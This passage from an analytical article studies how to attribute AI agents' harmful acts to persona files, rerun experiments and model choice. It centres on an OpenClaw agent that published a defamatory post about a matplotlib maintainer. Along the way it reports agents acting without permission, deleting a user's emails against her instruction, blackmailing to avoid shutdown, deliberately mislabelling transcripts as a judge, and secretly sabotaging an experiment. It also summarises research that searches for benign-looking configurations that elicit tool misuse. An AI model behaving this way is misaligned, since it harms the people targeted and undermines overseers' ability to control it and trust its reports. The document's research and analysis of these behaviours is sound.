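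The claim that Eko's behaviour had the characteristics of play is less secure. A language model scored agents for self-made rules, varied repetition, make-believe and activity for its own sake. The published scores come only from agents that had SOUL.md, and the comparison with agents without the file covered only the range of activities. The persona in SOUL.md could therefore have made the same activities more playful without adding new ones.

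The template for Eko's memory file may also have prompted its experiments. The researchers were struck by how often agents stated a hypothesis, tested it and recorded the result. The template included a "hypothesis" label, with instructions to note the evidence and what would confirm or refute the idea. The agents without SOUL.md still had it, so the comparison can't show whether Claude would have experimented as methodically without the template.

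The conclusion about learning is well supported. After 30 hours, the agents placed an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point in an hour, compared with 3.5 for new agents. Both groups had the same SOUL.md, so the persona can't explain the gap. When the researchers erased one agent's notes on how to produce extra blocks, the number of towers it built fell from about six to two. The persona may still have encouraged the exploring that produced the notes.

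Six agents also discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher, which the researchers hadn't known. No instruction to the agents mentioned this, so they learned it from the island itself. The effect came from a line of code that GPT-5.5 had added, without being asked, when it generated the island's script. The researchers could trace the effect because they had the code.

### What a claim of emergence should disclose

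Suppose somebody reports that an OpenClaw agent spontaneously wrote on Moltbook that it was conscious. To judge whether the post was spontaneous, readers need the files the model received, including its memory and Moltbook's instructions, the message that triggered the run, and the exact model version. They also need results from runs in which any lines that might have prompted the post were removed.

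In this invented case, a scheduled check triggered the run, and the owner had never edited the default SOUL.md. Somebody reran the agent 50 times in each condition from the same saved state.

| Files | Runs with a post about the agent's own consciousness |
|---|---|
| All original text | 18 of 50 |
| Without "You're becoming someone" | 17 of 50 |
| Without Moltbook's suggestion to discuss agent life | 4 of 50 |
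| Without either line | 3 of 50 |

Most of the posts depended on Moltbook's suggestion, even though the owner could truthfully report that nobody had prompted the agent or written anything about consciousness for it. The line from SOUL.md made no detectable difference. The three remaining posts might reflect a disposition of the model, or they might be responses to other agents' posts in the saved feed. To attribute them to the model, the experimenter would need to find similar posts when the agent runs with other files and feeds.

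A good report should also disclose how the example was found. If agents wrote a particular kind of post only once in 10,000 posts, Li's collection would still contain about 23 of them. Somebody could publish screenshots of all 23 without inventing anything, and readers would get a very misleading picture of what the agents usually wrote.

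## Work out what the file contributed to a harmful act

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library. Shambaugh had rejected the agent's code for making matplotlib slightly faster because the project requires a human to take part in every contribution, and because the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes how the agent then looked up his past work and personal information and wrote a blog post accusing him of insecurity and prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long and included invented details. The agent later apologised.

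The aggressive tone of the agent's SOUL.md made the file seem a likely cause of the post when the operator released it. Whether the file is to blame depends on how often the agent would have published such a post with a different one, which nobody can establish by reading the file.

### What the operator disclosed

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator described the agent as a kind of social experiment, with the job of finding and fixing bugs in scientific software, and mentioned switching between models from several providers. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. (One clause of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", almost certainly because a "not" is missing.)

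The agent's SOUL.md resembled OpenClaw's default but was more forceful.

| Default SOUL.md | MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md |
|---|---|
| "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| "Have opinions." | "Have strong opinions." |
| "Be resourceful before asking." | "Be resourceful. Always figure it out first." |

Other lines included "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". All of this could plausibly make an agent more combative. But the file also contained "Don't be an asshole" and a preference for "charm over cruelty", and the attack is hard to reconcile with either.

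A rule missing from the file may also matter. OpenClaw's earlier template included a rule about asking before acting externally, but Rathbun's file does not. If the agent started from that template, either the operator or the agent deleted the line most likely to have prevented the post.

It isn't clear who wrote the file. Shambaugh attributes the misspelt lines to a person but thinks many of the others read like AI writing. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" or the line about free speech was added. The agent may also have rewritten the file at the operator's request, partly in OpenClaw's words, though Shambaugh doesn't discuss this possibility. The file's advice to stop hedging with "it depends" closely resembles a line in the prompt that OpenClaw offers for making SOUL.md blunter.

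Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person wrote it. Some of his best evidence comes from GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. He found that the agent's account was active day and night for 59 hours and that the attack appeared eight hours in. Software was probably running the account, but the operator could still have messaged the agent at any point.

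Much of the rest depends on the word of an anonymous operator. The SOUL.md could be an invention, although the agent posted a matching copy without the last few lines. Because the agent switched between models, it is hard to say which one wrote the attack. The operator also deleted the agent's virtual machine, which left its internal structure "unrecoverable", according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*

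Researchers have sometimes cited the case with more confidence than this evidence allows. Wilson and colleagues cite Shambaugh for documented personality drift, and they kept their own agents from editing SOUL.md for that reason. But Shambaugh treats self-editing as only one possible explanation. The AI Incident Database's page on *SOUL.md* is more cautiously worded, with "Allegedly" in the incident's title.

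The operator had also told the agent to blog frequently about its work and to document its engagement on GitHub, and this instruction may be as important as anything in SOUL.md. The agent might well have written about the rejection whatever its persona was. If so, SOUL.md may have affected how hostile the post was more than whether it appeared.

### Rerunning the decision

To measure what a file contributed, an investigator can rerun the agent from just before the harmful act.

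1. Restore the effective context, including the chat history and any scheduled reminders. Rathbun's operator usually answered its questions about comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me", which is as much a suspect as any line in SOUL.md.
2. Decide what counts as the act, such as an attempt to publish false claims about a named person. Replace the real tools with simulated ones that record the attempt, so that the reruns can't harm anyone.
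3. Run the agent at least 100 times from the same saved state. Even that may be too few, since an act with a true rate of 1 in 100 will be absent from 37 per cent of such batches.
4. Remove the suspect lines one at a time and then together, with the same number of runs for each version. If a restraint has disappeared from the file, test a version that restores it.
5. Run the same versions on other models.

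The fourth step includes restoring lines because a missing instruction can also lead to harm. *Is crabby-rathbun a misaligned agent?* mentions an agent that deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, even though she had told it not to. Her instruction had dropped out of the context when the software condensed the conversation.

Removing lines only one at a time can be misleading. Suppose an agent publishes an attack in 12 of 100 runs when its file contains both "Don't stand down" and "You're a programming God". The table gives two invented sets of results.

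| Suspect lines left in the file | Attacks per 100 runs if either line is enough | Attacks per 100 runs if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 12 | 12 |
| Only "Don't stand down" | 11 | 3 |
| Only "You're a programming God" | 11 | 3 |
| Neither | 3 | 3 |

In the middle column, removing either line makes almost no difference. An investigator who only removed one line at a time would conclude that neither contributed, although together they add 9 attacks per hundred runs. In the last column, removing either line prevents 9 attacks. Crediting each line with 9 would give a total of 18, when the file adds only 9.

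Testing all 16 combinations of four suspect lines would take 1,600 runs. It makes sense to remove all four first and test the other combinations only if that changes the rate.

Nobody can now restore Rathbun's full context, but someone could still test the models that were available in February with the published SOUL.md and the public GitHub discussion. This could show that the file can produce such an attack, but not that it caused this one. The same limit applies to the instructions xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies.

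### Calculating the excess

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an investigator has the complete context and finds that model A publishes an attack in 12 of 100 runs with the file and in 3 of 100 without it. Model B publishes one in 1 of 100 runs with the same file.

With model A, the file adds 9 attacks per hundred runs. Dividing this excess by the rate with the file gives the excess fraction:

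excess fraction = (rate with file − rate without file) / rate with file = (0.12 − 0.03)/0.12 = 0.75

The excess is therefore 75 per cent of the attacks that occur under the file. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate the share of lung cancer among smokers that is due to smoking.

The figure is meaningful only if the saved context matches the one in which the agent acted and removing the file changes nothing else. The second condition fails if the software replaces the file with a built-in identity.

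With 100 runs per condition, chance leaves the excess fraction very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 14 to 93 per cent. If 1,000 runs per condition gave the same rates, the interval would be about 63 to 83 per cent.

The calculation also doesn't show whether the file prevents some attacks while causing others. Suppose each of the 100 runs has a fixed outcome with the file and a fixed outcome without it. If the 3 runs that lead to an attack without the file are among the 12 that do so with it, the file caused the other 9 attacks. But "Don't be an asshole" might prevent those 3 attacks while the rest of the file causes 12 different ones. The rates would be the same, but all 12 attacks would have depended on the file. Leaving chance aside, 75 per cent is therefore the minimum share of attacks that depended on the file, and it is the actual share only if the file never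 prevents an attack.

To treat 75 per cent as the probability that one particular attack needed the file, an investigator has to assume that nothing distinguishes that attack from the others. If the agent's log contained a message from the operator ordering the attack, the figure from runs without that message would be irrelevant.

### Why the shares can exceed 100 per cent

The same calculation works for the model. Replacing model A with model B while keeping the file reduces the attacks from 12 to 1, so 11 of the 12, or 92 per cent, depended on using model A rather than B. The file's 75 per cent and the model's 92 per cent add up to 167 per cent.

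The shares need not add up to 100 per cent. An attack that needed both the file and model A counts towards both figures, because changing either would have prevented it.

To see how much depends on the combination, the investigator also needs to run model B without the file. Suppose this again gives 1 attack in 100 runs.

| Attacks per 100 runs | With the file | Without the file |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 3 |
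| Model B | 1 | 1 |

Of the 12 attacks, one would also have occurred with model B and no file. Switching to model A, still without the file, adds 2, and giving model B the file adds none. The remaining 9 occur only when model A has the file, so they are an interaction effect. The first calculation attributed these same 9 attacks to the file. An operator who reports that "the file caused 75 per cent of the attacks" is correct about model A, but the file did no measurable harm with model B.

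### Experiments that vary the instructions

In Anthropic's 2025 research on agentic misalignment, models in some fictional scenarios blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), changed a single sentence in a prompt to see how this affected the model's behaviour.

The model had to label 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction for ethical reasons. The label recorded whether Claude had followed the instruction, so the correct one was always "non-compliant". One version of the prompt warned that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. A second version gave the same warning about the "compliant" label, and a third left the warning out.

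Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of calls with the first warning, 16.7 per cent with the reversed warning and 27.8 per cent with no warning. The first warning's excess fraction is (85.6 − 27.8)/85.6, or 68 per cent, compared with no warning, and 80 per cent compared with the reversed warning. The two differ because the reversed warning gives a judge inclined to protect such refusals a reason to label them correctly. An excess fraction therefore needs a description of the alternative prompt.

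The warning described a consequence but didn't assign the model a goal or ask for false labels. The model seems to have mislabelled calls because of its own preferences about that consequence. With the first version, GPT-5.5 mislabelled only 11.1 per cent of calls and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1 per cent. Lynch and colleagues caution that they chose transcripts about values that Claude models often defend, so these figures don't show that other companies' models are generally more reliable judges.

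Changing the definition of compliance also had a large effect. With a stricter definition and the first warning, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6 to 6.7 per cent. But it gave no valid label in 75.6 per cent of calls, mostly because it declined to. It gave the correct label in about 18 per cent, compared with at most 14 per cent before. Declining is much better than giving a false answer, and Anthropic's constitution permits it, but an operator who counted only wrong labels would think the new wording had made the judge accurate.

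Lynch and colleagues also ran one scenario on twelve models, 20 times each. The model worked as a research agent at an AI company, and the scenario gave it a history of objecting to an experiment on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in 1, and the other ten models never did. Many of the other models intervened without permission but told the team. With only 20 runs, Gemini's true rate in this scenario could be anywhere from about 34 to 74 per cent. The researchers had also refined the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have made its rate unusually high.

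### Whether the prompt creates the behaviour

Sceptics argue that such experiments cause the behaviour they are said to reveal. A commenter on Shambaugh's first post complained that Anthropic had prompted its models to go rogue, removed their guardrails and given them all the information they needed to misbehave.

Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they searched for scenarios in which models would fail and that the details often suited the models they were testing. That is a good reason not to treat the rates as forecasts, because scenarios revised until a model misbehaves aren't a random sample of office work.

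The prompt's influence is a weaker objection to the claim that the models have a problem. If the prompt alone caused the behaviour, other models should have behaved in much the same way, but most did not secretly interfere with the experiment. The prompt and the model's susceptibility can each account for most of a model's harmful acts, as in the example where their shares added up to 167 per cent.

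The usual reply to the objection is that a safe model should withstand ordinary instructions, because developers can't choose what operators write in SOUL.md and many operators will write something careless. The disagreement is largely about which instructions are ordinary. "Have strong opinions" clearly counts, and an explicit order to ruin someone's reputation clearly doesn't. Shambaugh is struck most by how ordinary Rathbun's file is, since it contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards. "Everything else is fair game", which follows the line about not being an asshole, is less innocent, but an operator could easily write it as a joke.

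### Harmless-looking configurations

In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) tested this more systematically by searching for ordinary configurations that lead agents to misuse their tools. They took the 473 most downloaded skills from ClawHub, a public collection of skills for OpenClaw, and had a model suggest 1,590 harmful actions that the skills might make possible. For each action, a model repeatedly edited a default set of OpenClaw files, and the researchers ran the resulting agents with simulated tools. They instructed the editing model not to request the harmful action or use manipulative tactics.

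The search tried up to 125 configurations at a time. In 39.2 per cent of cases, it found one that led to the harmful action, and it succeeded for at least one harmful action in 75.1 per cent of the skills. A separate AI judge rated 91.8 per cent of the successful configurations as benign.

Agents sometimes interpreted a vague instruction in an extreme way without checking with the user. When a tool call went wrong, their attempts to fix it sometimes made things worse. They often followed a user's instruction without mentioning that it conflicted with a safety warning. They were more likely to act without confirmation during scheduled checks than when a user was talking to them, and 68.7 per cent of the successful configurations included a change to HEARTBEAT.md. Rathbun's operator had told it to create scheduled reminders for almost everything, so this tendency to act without confirmation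 could have contributed to the attack.

The 39.2 per cent is the share of searches that found a harmful action, not the rate at which personalised agents do harm. Each search ran each configuration once and stopped at the first success. Suppose an agent takes a certain harmful action in 0.4 per cent of runs whatever its files contain. Over 125 runs, the action would occur at least once 39 per cent of the time (1 − 0.996¹²⁵ ≈ 0.39), and the search would report that run's configuration as dangerous even though it had made no difference. In one of the paper's case studies, an agent impersonated a user on Slack, a workplace messaging service, although the search hadn't changed any configuration files.

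Chance probably doesn't explain most of the results, since the successes share recognisable patterns. But to find out how much each configuration contributed, someone would need to run the agent many times with that configuration and many times with the default files, then calculate how much more often the harmful act occurred with the configuration.

The search succeeded by changing a single file for only 8.3 per cent of the actions. Most successes involved changes to two or three files. This supports testing suspect lines together, because each change may be harmless without the others. However, configurations with several changes built on earlier attempts, so they also had more chances to succeed.

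In a smaller comparison of five models, the success rate ranged from 32.5 per cent for GLM-4.7-flash to 75.3 per cent for Ministral-3-14b. The researchers searched for new configurations for each model, so the results don't show whether a configuration that leads one model to cause harm would also lead another to.

When the researchers had a user ask directly for the harmful action, the agent complied in only 1.3 per cent of cases, compared with 38.2 per cent for the search on the same set of skills. The gap is partly due to the search's many attempts, but it also suggests that a model may refuse an obviously harmful request yet fail to detect that an ordinary preference is leading it towards the same action. Tests that use only explicit requests would miss this.

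### Contribution and responsibility

An excess fraction doesn't establish who is to blame. The 75 per cent attributed to the file can include the effects of the operator's lines, the framework's template and the agent's own edits, and separating them requires different comparisons. Suppose model A publishes an attack in 5 of 100 runs with OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, compared with 3 without a persona and 12 with the operator's version. The template then adds 2 attacks per 100 runs, and the operator's version adds another 7.

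| Whose contribution | Comparison | Attacks per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever edited SOUL.md | Edited file and default template | 12 and 5 |
| The framework's author | Default template and no persona | 5 and 3 |
| The model's developer | Model A and model B with the edited file | 12 and 1 |

These comparisons measure the effects of each party's choices, but responsibility also depends on what each party could foresee and prevent. If Rathbun would have published the attack just as often without its SOUL.md, the file contributed nothing, but the operator still gave the agent the means to publish under its own name, told it to respond without asking, and kept it running for six days after the attack. Conversely, an operator who wrote "Be resourceful" might have contributed to a harmful act without having any reason to expect it.

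*Is crabby-rathbun a misaligned agent?* distinguishes between an agent's instructions and its operator's intentions. It argues that the attack was consistent with the instructions in SOUL.md, especially "Don't stand down", but contrary to the operator's stated aim of contributing to scientific software. The distinction is useful, but the paper overlooks the line "Don't be an asshole", under the heading "The Only Real Rule". If the agent followed some of its instructions and broke another, neither an operator's claim that the model disobeyed nor a developer's claim that it did as it was told would fully explain the attack.

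The article recommends replacing vague traits with rules such as never publishing anything about an identifiable person without the operator's approval. An operator could test the rule by adding it and rerunning the agent, or enforce it by making the software require approval before it publishes anything. OpenClaw's author can make that setting easy to find or turn it on by default, and model developers can train models to refuse to write personal attacks. Any one of these measures might have prevented the post, so each party may bear substantial responsibility. One party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's.

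Shambaugh quotes a comment in which the agent's account argued that an operator who gives guidance only after an incident is less responsible than one who urged restraint beforehand. But failing to set limits in advance is a reason to hold the operator more responsible. The comment is also muddled about whether the agent had deployed itself, so it is poor evidence of what the operator did.

Shambaugh wants rules that make operators liable for their agents, ways to trace an agent to its operator, and obligations for platforms to enforce the rules. He argues that whether somebody ordered the attack matters less than people think, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. That is reasonable when deciding whether such agents need regulation, but someone deciding what to fix needs to know whether the operator ordered the attack, because rewriting SOUL.md won't stop an operator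 who wants to harass people.

An attack by Ash, the agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues, had a much clearer cause. A researcher posing as Ash's owner described a fictional emergency, made defamatory claims about a person and asked Ash to spread the word. Ash emailed its entire mailing list and tried to post the claims on Moltbook. Without that request, Ash would almost certainly not have sent the emails, whatever SOUL.md contained. In a real attack of this kind, most of the blame would fall on the impostor, who wrote none of the agent's files, but the operator and developers would still have to explain why an agent could send such claims to so many people without checking who had asked.
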